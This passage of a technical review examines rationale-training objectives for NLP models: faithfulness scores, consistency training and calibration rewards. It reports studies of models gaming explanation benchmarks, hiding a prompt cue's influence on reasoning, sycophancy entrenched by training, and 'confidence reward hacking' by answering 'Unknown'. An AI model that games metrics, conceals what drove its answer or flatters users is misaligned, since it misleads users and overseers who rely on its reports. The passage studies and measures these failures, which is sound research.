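Suppose the probability is 0.95 on the full input and 0.85 on the rationale, so *A* is 0.90. If an empty input gives 0.80, *A*₀ is 0.85 and the normalised score is 0.33. If an empty input gives 0.10, *A*₀ is 0.15 and the score is 0.88. For fact-checking, the natural baseline would be the claim without its document.

### Deleted text creates unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training doesn't include documents with most of their sentences replaced by mask tokens. If the label changes on such an input, the cause could be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019, and it affects the claim-only test as well as the reward. A lower score without the document could mean that the network relies more on evidence or that it handles a missing document less well.

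Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained network, because the deletion did change that network's output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the training data, the output depends partly on the random initial weights and on settings the designers chose for other reasons.

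They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask token and records the change in the model's confidence. But the training data never contained a mask token on its own, so the model's confidence on that input, and therefore the importance score, is largely arbitrary.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training item that kept the correct label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on inputs with randomly deleted words by up to 22.9 points.

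Training on reduced inputs also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal lowers a model's confidence the most, starting from random selections and keeping any small change that lowered confidence further. On FEVER, removing the tokens they found lowered confidence by an average of 37.7 points in standard models and 24.1 points in models trained on reduced inputs. On MultiRC, the drops were 40.0 and 27.0 points. Sufficiency changed by less than two points on either dataset.

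Hase and colleagues see this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores, because it is easier to find a selection that pushes confidence to an extreme when the model has never seen similar inputs. That is plausible, but part of the difference may be real. A model trained on inputs cut to a tenth of their text has learned to use whatever evidence remains, so it may depend less on any particular part.

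The objection applies to the reward of Atanasova and colleagues, because their extra predictions don't train the label head on partial text, but their use of mask tokens reduces the problem. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of standard models and found that mask tokens were one of the two least disruptive. Replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more.

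Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the remedy further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask from 0 to 100% of the tokens in the other half. They then check whether the masked inputs in an evaluation look unusual, using a statistical test on the network's internal activations. Passing the test does not prove that there is no problem. Hooker and colleagues had earlier proposed retraining the model after deleting the supposedly important text, but this takes a lot of computation and evaluates a different model from the one in use.

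Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 datasets in this way. Explanation techniques that mask words were then generally more faithful than gradient techniques. The 2020 diagnostic study found the opposite overall ranking. In that study, occlusion was hardly better than random scores on BERT, possibly in part because inputs with masked words were unfamiliar to the model.

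### Evidence that appears more than once

Atanasova and colleagues attribute the high completeness figures mainly to the alternative rationales in FEVER and Movies. They also suspect that the network learned misleading cues, and the claim-only test supports this suspicion.

The difference between training and testing probably makes the problem of redundant evidence worse. In the example of the two Crawford sentences, suppose the claim alone does not settle the label. If a draw keeps only one of them, both the selection and the rest of the document preserve the label, so the reward is close to zero or negative. The reward is high when a draw keeps both, because then only the selection preserves the label. Training therefore favours selecting all the evidence. At test time on FEVER and Movies, however, the network outputs a single sentence, and the other copy stays in the document. Even a network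 that had learned perfectly to select all the evidence would do badly on completeness.

Completeness is much better on MultiRC, at 67.0%, perhaps because the rationale can contain several sentences. But sufficiency is lower there too, so labels on MultiRC may instead change more easily with any deletion. A comparison with randomly chosen sentences would help to separate these explanations, but Atanasova and colleagues do not report one for sufficiency or completeness. Madsen and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if masking its tokens hurts performance more than masking random ones.

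A model can also predict the same label when the evidence it needs really is missing. In an example from Atanasova's thesis, the evidence lacks a word that modifies a number. Human annotators judged the remaining text insufficient to support the claim, but two of the models still treated it as sufficient. If models fill such gaps themselves, an unchanged label does not show that the remaining text contains a second copy of the evidence.

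Madsen and colleagues deal with redundancy by masking text in stages. They mask the most important tokens, say a tenth of the text, then recalculate the importance of the remaining tokens before masking the next tenth. Once the first Crawford sentence is masked, the second becomes important, and the technique gets credit for finding it. This works well for techniques that rank all the words, but a network that outputs one fixed selection can't revise it after each masking. Sun still counts kept and changed labels but averages over many rationale sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

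The tension between sufficiency and completeness is not specific to these datasets. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, but they don't conclude that either test is faulty. In their view, "faithfulness" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, so anyone who picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

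Atanasova and colleagues give both tests equal weight in their reward without such a justification. A reader who wants to verify a fact-check mostly needs enough evidence, which is what sufficiency measures. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden cue needs to see everything the model used, so a completeness of 83.6% is a serious failing for an audit.

### When the training signal is also the test

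The faithfulness objective rewards sufficiency and completeness, and the results table reports the same two properties. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and call the measurement a control experiment because they expected the properties to improve. The test items were new to the network, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement. But a measure can stop being informative once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

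Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far this can go in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They left a classifier and its explanations unchanged and put a second model in front to detect whether an input is an ordinary document, a rationale on its own or a document without its rationale. The system returns the classifier's normal output for ordinary documents, but assigns the predicted label full confidence for a rationale alone and zero confidence for a document without its rationale.

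For example, a classifier might be 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident once the rationale is removed. The rationale's completeness on the *ERASER* scale, where higher is better, is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the classifier instead detects that the remaining review is incomplete and reports a confidence of 0, completeness rises to its maximum of 0.7.

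On Movies, this trick raised the completeness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while label F1 stayed at 92.4. Explanations made of random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 of LIME, the best technique without the trick. On MultiRC, random explanations rose from 0.10 to 0.75 with no change in label F1. On FEVER, they rose from 0.04 to 0.91, while label F1 fell from 90.7 to 90.0. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the two scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, because progress on a good benchmark should require progress on the underlying problem.

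A network trained with the faithfulness reward is unlikely to learn this trick by itself, because with REINFORCE the reward changes which sentences the network selects and does not directly change how it responds to partial documents. The completeness of 83.6% is also evidence against it, since a network that recognised documents without their rationale and changed its label would have a completeness close to zero. The risk is greater for methods that backpropagate a faithfulness loss through the label prediction.

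Using a separate judge does not solve the problem. In EVAL-X, researchers train an independent model as the judge on randomly masked texts, then check whether it can predict the correct label from the rationale. They do this to catch rationales that merely encode the label, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

Hsia and colleagues got past this check with a simple rule that used no information about how the classifier reached its decision. The rule took the classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words, the judge was right on 83.7% of reviews, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. The method only raises an alarm if the drop exceeds 10%, so the selected words passed as good evidence.

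Despite these results, the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still describes sufficiency and completeness as widely adopted measures of faithfulness. They remain useful for comparing explanations that were not optimised for them. For a network trained on them, a test that was not used in training and deletes none of the input would be more convincing. The symmetric version of FEVER meets both conditions, but Atanasova and colleagues report no results on it.

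## How can training keep rationales steady when the input barely changes?

Earlier studies had found that insignificant changes to an input can alter an explanation a lot. If a fact-checking model selects a different sentence as its rationale after someone removes an unimportant adjective, a reader has little reason to trust either rationale. To prevent this, Atanasova and colleagues use a data consistency objective, which hides a few words and trains the network to score the sentences as it did before. This changes the input less than the faithfulness objective does, which deletes whole sentences and checks whether the label changes.

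### From masked words to a loss

During training, the network scores the sentences of an item as usual. It then scores a copy in which mask tokens replace *K* randomly chosen words. If *p* stands for the original scores and *p*_M for the scores on the masked copy, the loss is

*L*_DC = |*p* − *p*_M|.

The table shows this calculation for the Bernardo item. The original scores come from Atanasova and colleagues, but the masked scores are invented for illustration.

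| Sentence | Original score | Masked score (invented) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| S15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| S16 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S17 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| S18 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| S19 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| S20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The differences add up to 0.6, an average of 0.086 per sentence. Atanasova and colleagues don't specify whether they use the sum or the average. No score moved by more than 0.2, but the rationale changed because S18 fell below the threshold of 0.5 and S19 reached it. The loss depends on the scores themselves, so it also penalises movements that leave the selection unchanged. The scores change smoothly with the network's parameters, so backpropagation can handle this loss without REINFORCE.

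*K* is 10 for MultiRC and FEVER and 1 for Movies. Atanasova and colleagues say they tried values of 2, 5 and 10, so either that list or the 1 for Movies is probably a misprint. Ten words are about 3% of an average MultiRC or FEVER document, while one word is about 0.1% of an average movie review.

They chose the absolute difference over the squared difference because a random draw sometimes hides an important word, and they didn't want to penalise the large change in scores that follows. Suppose the network scores S17 at 0.7 in nine masked copies and at 0.1 in a tenth that lacks the name "Flynn". The score with the smallest total absolute difference from all ten is the median, 0.7, while the score with the smallest total squared difference is the mean, 0.64. The squared loss would therefore lower S17's normal score because of one unusual copy. The absolute loss is less affected by that copy,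 although the copy still adds 0.6 to the total.

### Consistent with what?

The 2020 diagnostic study by Atanasova and colleagues used a different measure, called dataset consistency. They took pairs of different inputs and computed two distances for each pair, one between the network's internal activations and one between the explanations. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. For example, suppose three pairs have activation distances of 1, 3 and 5. If their explanation distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation is 1. If the first two explanation distances are swapped, it is 0.5.

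The 2020 measure also requires different explanations for inputs that the network processes differently, but the 2021 training loss does not. A network that gave every sentence of every document a score of 0.2 would have a data consistency loss of zero, but its rationales would be useless. The 2020 measure would detect this, because all the distances between explanations would be zero and there would be nothing to rank. In supervised training, the loss on the human marks prevents this outcome, since a constant score fits the marks badly.

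A steady rationale can still be irrelevant, for instance if the network selects S1 for the Bernardo item with and without the masks.

### What the loss changed

Atanasova and colleagues compared the network's outputs on test items with its outputs on masked copies of them. Lower values mean steadier outputs.

| Dataset | Training | Difference in label confidence | Difference in rationale scores |
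|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Base loss | 0.03 | 3.68 |
| FEVER | With data consistency | 0.02 | 2.56 |
| MultiRC | Base loss | 0.09 | 7.83 |
| MultiRC | With data consistency | 0.05 | 3.01 |
| Movies | Base loss | 0.04 | 2.34 |
| Movies | With data consistency | 0.01 | 1.72 |

Atanasova and colleagues don't state the unit of the rationale differences. The values exceed 1, so they cannot be averages of scores between 0 and 1, but they could be percentage points or sums over all the sentences in a document. Whatever the unit, the relative reductions are 30% on FEVER, 62% on MultiRC and 26% on Movies. On MultiRC, the standard deviation also fell from 2.87 to 0.89, so items with very unstable rationales became rarer.

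An improvement is unsurprising because, as with faithfulness, the training signal and the test measure the same property. The reduction on MultiRC is still notably large. It also matters most there, because a MultiRC rationale contains every sentence that scores above the threshold, so small changes in score can add or remove sentences.

Atanasova and colleagues observe that differences in rationale scores are smallest on Movies, which has the longest documents, and suggest that explanations vary more for short inputs. A simpler explanation may be that the Movies inputs changed less. If they masked as many words in the test as in training, each review lost one word, while the much shorter FEVER and MultiRC documents lost ten.

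They also show a MultiRC item that asks which colours a girl called Lucy definitely used in a picture. The proposed answer, yellow and purple, is correct. The network trained with only the base loss selected three sentences, which mention her mother's purple dress, the yellow feathers of her pet bird, and that she draws her family. The network trained with data consistency left out the sentence about the family, which names no colour, and its confidence in the label was 0.99 rather than 0.98. Atanasova and colleagues report that the objective often removes unrelated sentences, and it slightly improved agreement with human rationales on all three datasets. But the example compares two networks on one unaltered input, so it shows that the rationale became more relevant, without testing whether it stays steady when the input changes.

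### When the rationale ought to change

Suppose "Flynn" occurs only in S17 and the random draw masks it. The document then no longer contains Bernardo's surname, so S17 no longer helps to reject "Smith". A good rationale should change, but the loss penalises the network for lowering S17's score.

When ten words are masked in a document of 303 tokens, any particular word has about a 3% chance of being hidden per draw. The loss therefore mostly trains the network on unimportant changes, and using the absolute difference limits the harm from the others. The risk is greater when many words matter, as in a chain of evidence where each name or number is necessary. One remedy would be to apply the penalty only if the label stays the same, but Atanasova and colleagues don't report this variant.

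Random masking has this problem because nobody checks whether a masked word matters. The alternative is to choose a change that shouldn't matter and train the model to ignore it. Researchers have done this with models that write out their reasoning.

### The same reasoning with and without a cue

A written rationale has no sentence scores to subtract, and two texts can give the same reason in different words. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) therefore use the text itself as the training target. They want to stop models from following a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, and then justifying B without mentioning the remark.

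In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 reasons that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt contains a cue towards another option, it argues that oil can break down and increase the nutrients. Each rationale looks reasonable on its own, so readers can only tell that the cue changed the reasoning by comparing the two.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

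1. The model answers a question without a cue and writes out its reasoning *r*.
2. The researchers add a cue towards a randomly chosen option, which gives a new prompt *x*⁺.
3. They fine-tune the model to write *r* in response to *x*⁺.

The loss is the usual one for imitating a text, −Σ ln *p*(*r*ₜ | *x*⁺, earlier words of *r*), where *r*ₜ is the next word or part of a word. It needs no correct answers or human rationales. The cue suggests a random option, so it is sometimes right. Chua and colleagues wanted the reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, and if the cue had always been wrong, the model would have learned to avoid the suggested option.

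They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only cue in training was a suggested answer, worded in many ways and placed at various points in the prompt. They trained a control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

The main measure is the biased reasoning rate. If a model picks a particular wrong option 30% of the time with a cue towards it and 7% without one, the rate is 23 percentage points. The questions came from datasets not in the training data.

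| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training almost eliminated the effect of the familiar cue and reduced the effect of most others. It barely reduced the effect of an argument for a wrong answer, perhaps because the model copies flawed steps from the argument instead of just favouring an option. It didn't reduce the effect of the order of the options. A question always presents its options in some order, so the model has no version without the cue to learn from.

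Chua and colleagues also read 971 reasoning texts to see how often biased reasoning was coherent, meaning that its steps fit together and support the wrong answer. In one case, the model argued that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth because it shows businesses are switching to newer technology. Such reasoning is hard to catch without knowing the subject. Training reduced the share of all responses with coherent biased reasoning from 27.2% to 15.1%.

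Accuracy on questions without a cue fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control model scored 61.1%, so the small loss probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

Chua and colleagues argue that the training makes reasoning more faithful, by which they mean that it better lets people predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue implies that the answer would be the same without it, and the training makes this true more often. But it doesn't teach the model to disclose when a cue has influenced its answer. When the models followed a suggested answer, the original model mentioned the suggestion in 4% of cases and the trained model in none.

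BCT also failed on reworded questions, the change most similar to random masking. Chua and colleagues rephrased each question in ten ways without changing the correct answer, then measured the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy is 0 bits if all ten answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training, so a model that has learned to ignore a user's opinion can still change its answer when someone rewords the question.

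### Newer models and other targets

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated BCT on newer models and added activation consistency training (ACT). ACT compares internal activations for the prompts with and without the cue, over the closing text that both prompts share. The loss is the squared distance between the activations, averaged over layers and positions. The target activations come from the original model and stay fixed, so the trained model can't reduce the loss by giving everything the same activations.

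The table shows how often each model resisted a cue towards a wrong answer, and its accuracy without cues on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Resists: before | Resists: BCT | Resists: ACT | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: BCT | Accuracy: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
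| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, both methods raised resistance by about 10 to 15 points, usually without loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted most cues and had less to gain. ACT raised its resistance by 0.7 points, which could be chance, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on the GPT-3.5 responses from the 2024 work, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. A model should therefore be trained on its own reasoning, or at least on reasoning from a model of similar ability.

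These results concern answers, since Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's thinking mode and measured which option the models picked. Chua and colleagues read the reasoning texts, so their work remains the more direct evidence about explanations.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, place these methods under one formula,

*L* = E[*d*(*f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂))],

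where τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of the surroundings of an input *x*, *f* is whatever should stay the same, and *d* measures the difference. BCT uses the output text for *f* and ACT the activations. The formula also fits the loss of 2021, with random masks for τ, sentence scores for *f* and the absolute difference for *d*.

Gautam and colleagues tried two further choices of *f*. One of them, AttCT, trains models to keep their attention weights the same. It left about 2% of the original bias on average across five models, much less than BCT did. But they also tested Gemma 3 27B in conversations where a user rejects every answer, which can make the model write as if in distress. BCT almost eliminated this behaviour, while all three methods that match internal states made it worse.

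Consistency can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, pairs an output for the original input with an output for an altered version. It scores these pairs and converts the pair scores into a reward for each output.

### Consistently wrong

All of these methods assume that the model behaves well on the unaltered input. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To make models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, they fine-tuned them on conversations in which the user always gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 instead of 6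 for 48 and 18.

ACT increased the rate of sycophantic answers by 18.8 points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average but reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. The reduction was 48.5 points with BCT and 55.2 with ACT.

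Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. They say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their models often gave sycophantic answers even to the clean prompts, and these answers became the training targets. This explanation is plausible, although the clean prompt in their example only asks for a divisor and contains no opinion to agree with.

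Consistency training increased sycophancy mostly in models without ordinary instruction training. Across two sizes of Llama 3.1, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

### Ignoring useful cues too

Consistency training can weaken the influence of correct cues as well as wrong ones, which is another form of the decisive-word problem. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and a reinforcement learning method, RMCT, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study took questions that the models got wrong without help and added a cue towards either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, with about the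 same drop for each. Accuracy without cues fell by at most 5 points.

The training targets help explain this. The cue named the correct option in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but in 144 of those, Gemma's own answer without the cue was different, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion. This is less serious than ignoring a decisive word in a document, because a bare suggestion contains no evidence and a careful reader might disregard it too. Still, Chua and colleagues had found a related drawback in 2024. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that explicitly require a model to repeat a user's mistakes.

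A model can also seem steady because it tends to give the same answer whatever the question. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of the questions that had no cue. A model that usually answers D will seem to resist any cue towards A, B or C, just as a network with constant sentence scores would seem to have consistent rationales.

The effect also depended on the cue's position. Gupta and colleagues always placed it before the question in training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced the tendency to follow wrong cues by less than a tenth. A few attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer were still active. Resetting these heads to the values they take without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the cue was right, but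 this mostly made the models less resistant to wrong cues and did not teach them to distinguish right cues from wrong ones.

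## How can training make a rationale show how confident the model is?

A rationale can be relevant and consistent without showing how sure the model was of its answer. Atanasova and colleagues (2021) therefore add a confidence indication objective, which trains the network to produce sentence scores that predict its confidence in the label. Models that write out their reasoning have no sentence scores, so researchers mostly train them to state their confidence as a number. Researchers also want that number to match how often the model is right, which the 2021 objective does not require.

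### Four statistics and a linear layer

The linear layer that predicts the confidence takes four statistics of the sentence scores. For the Bernardo item, these are:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 |

The layer multiplies each statistic by a learned weight, adds a constant and outputs *p̂*, its prediction of the label confidence *p*. The loss is the absolute error:

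*L*_CI = |*p* − *p̂*|.

The network predicts False with a probability of 0.9, so the target is 0.9. If the layer outputs 0.75, the loss is 0.15. If the layer has learned to give the maximum a weight of 1 and ignore everything else, it outputs 0.9 and the loss is zero. Atanasova and colleagues again chose the absolute error to limit the effect of outliers, which here are sentences with a high score for the opposite class.

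The four statistics don't record which sentence received which score. If S1 and S20 swapped scores, the loss would stay the same, but the rationale would contain the irrelevant opening sentence instead of the one with Bernardo's name. Only the other loss terms keep the rationale relevant.

The layer can also reach a low loss without using the scores. If the network's confidence is between 0.97 and 0.99 on every item, a layer with four weights of zero and a constant of 0.98 is never wrong by more than 0.01, even if the rationales contain no information about confidence. Such a narrow range is realistic, because the example predictions that Atanasova and colleagues use to illustrate their objectives all have probabilities of 0.98 or 0.99.

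### A smaller gap, but from which side?

Atanasova and colleagues tested the objective by comparing the label confidence with the highest sentence score. For the Bernardo item, both are 0.9, so the gap is zero. The table gives the mean gap on test items, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | Base loss | With confidence indication |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.10 (0.17) | 0.05 (0.09) |
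| MultiRC | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.04 (0.09) |
| Movies | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.10) |

The gap halved on FEVER and shrank by more than half on Movies. On MultiRC it was already small, and because the figures are rounded, the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to 0.02. A reader who takes the top sentence's score as the network's confidence will be off by about 0.05 on average, so the score is useful only if the confidence varies by much more than that from item to item. Atanasova and colleagues don't report the error from always guessing the average confidence, so we can't tell from the table whether the rationales became informative or the score and the confidence merely became similar.

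The loss can also reduce the gap between the label confidence and the linear layer's prediction of it by changing either one. Suppose the label confidence is 0.95 and the linear layer predicts 0.70. Training can change the sentence scores until they predict 0.95, which makes the rationale more informative about an existing prediction. It can also lower the label confidence to 0.70, which alters the prediction to fit the rationale. Atanasova and colleagues observe that both kinds of confidence move, usually without changing the label.

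They also show a positive film review whose predicted label did change. The base network and the network trained for confidence indication selected the same sentence, which praises the films as masterful and original. The base network labelled the review negative with a probability of 0.99, while the other correctly labelled it positive, also with 0.99. If the base network's sentence score had matched its confidence perfectly, that score would have led a reader to be 99% sure of the wrong label.

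*L*_CI aligns the two confidences with each other but does not compare them with the true label. Atanasova and colleagues write that the objective "re-calibrates" the network, but they mean this alignment, and they report no calibration error.

### Calibration after training on rationales

Supervised rationale training can itself change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of this match is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, we group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60% right, and gives another 50 at 0.5 and gets 50% right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

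Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, from arithmetic to sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they trained one model on answers alone and another on a rationale followed by the answer. They generated the rationales with GPT-3.5 and kept only those that led to the correct answer. To measure confidence, they sampled ten outputs per question and calculated the share that gave the most common answer.

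Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, compared with training on answers alone, but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets. It also improved calibration on 12 datasets. The table shows the best case, since it gives the average ECE for only the five tasks where ECE improved most.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
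| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

On these tasks, fine-tuning on answers alone ruined the model's calibration, but fine-tuning with rationales did not. On three of them, the model trained with rationales was better calibrated than the original model.

Across the datasets, gains in accuracy and calibration went together. The fitted line is

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × gain in accuracy + 0.046,

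with a correlation of 0.97. By this line, calibration still improves if accuracy falls by less than six points, which explains how more datasets could gain in calibration than in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues attribute the link to task difficulty, since rationales helped most on hard tasks. They also fit a line that predicts the accuracy gain from the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone. The published formula implies a gain on every task, so it probably lacks a minus sign. With the sign corrected, rationales help when that accuracy is below about 84%.

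Part of the link between accuracy and calibration may be arithmetic. If all ten samples always agree, the confidence is always 1 and the ECE is 1 minus the accuracy. Every extra point of accuracy then lowers the ECE by one point, even if the rationales have not made the model any better at recognising its own errors.

### A reward for stating the right probability

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

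*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average reward is then

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last form shows that the reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. For a success probability of 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
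|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with an 80% chance earns 0.64, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this result and extend it to other bounded scoring rules.

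They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer usually requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

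The comparison includes a model trained only for correctness, and the same model with an added classifier trained to predict whether its answers are right. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for perfect separation.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
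| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The classifier is a more demanding comparison than the model trained for correctness, which had never been trained to state a confidence. RLCR was slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA, without needing a second large model. On the other datasets, its ECE was only a little lower than the classifier's, but it separated right from wrong answers much better.

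AUROC matters here because a model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 62% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.62, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the correctness-only model stated between 85% and 100% confidence for nearly every answer, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

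The results on other models and subjects are less uniform. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. The reduction for Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23. When trained and tested on mathematics, RLCR matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10 but had a worse AUROC (0.67 against 0.78).

Damani and colleagues also found the model's analyses of mathematical answers rather generic, so they first fine-tuned a version on 500 analyses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on unrelated datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then entered a random number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

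### When a wrong answer earns more

The proof for RLCR depends on the weight of the Brier term. With a weight of *k*, a right answer earns 1 − *k*(1 − *q*)² and a wrong answer earns −*kq*². If the model states its true success probability, its average reward is

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

For a hard question with *p* = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.09 when *k* is 1 and −0.12 when *k* is 2. But a model that writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, because the answer counts as wrong and the confidence is accurate. With *k* = 2, writing "Unknown" therefore earns more than trying to answer whenever the success probability is below 0.5. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

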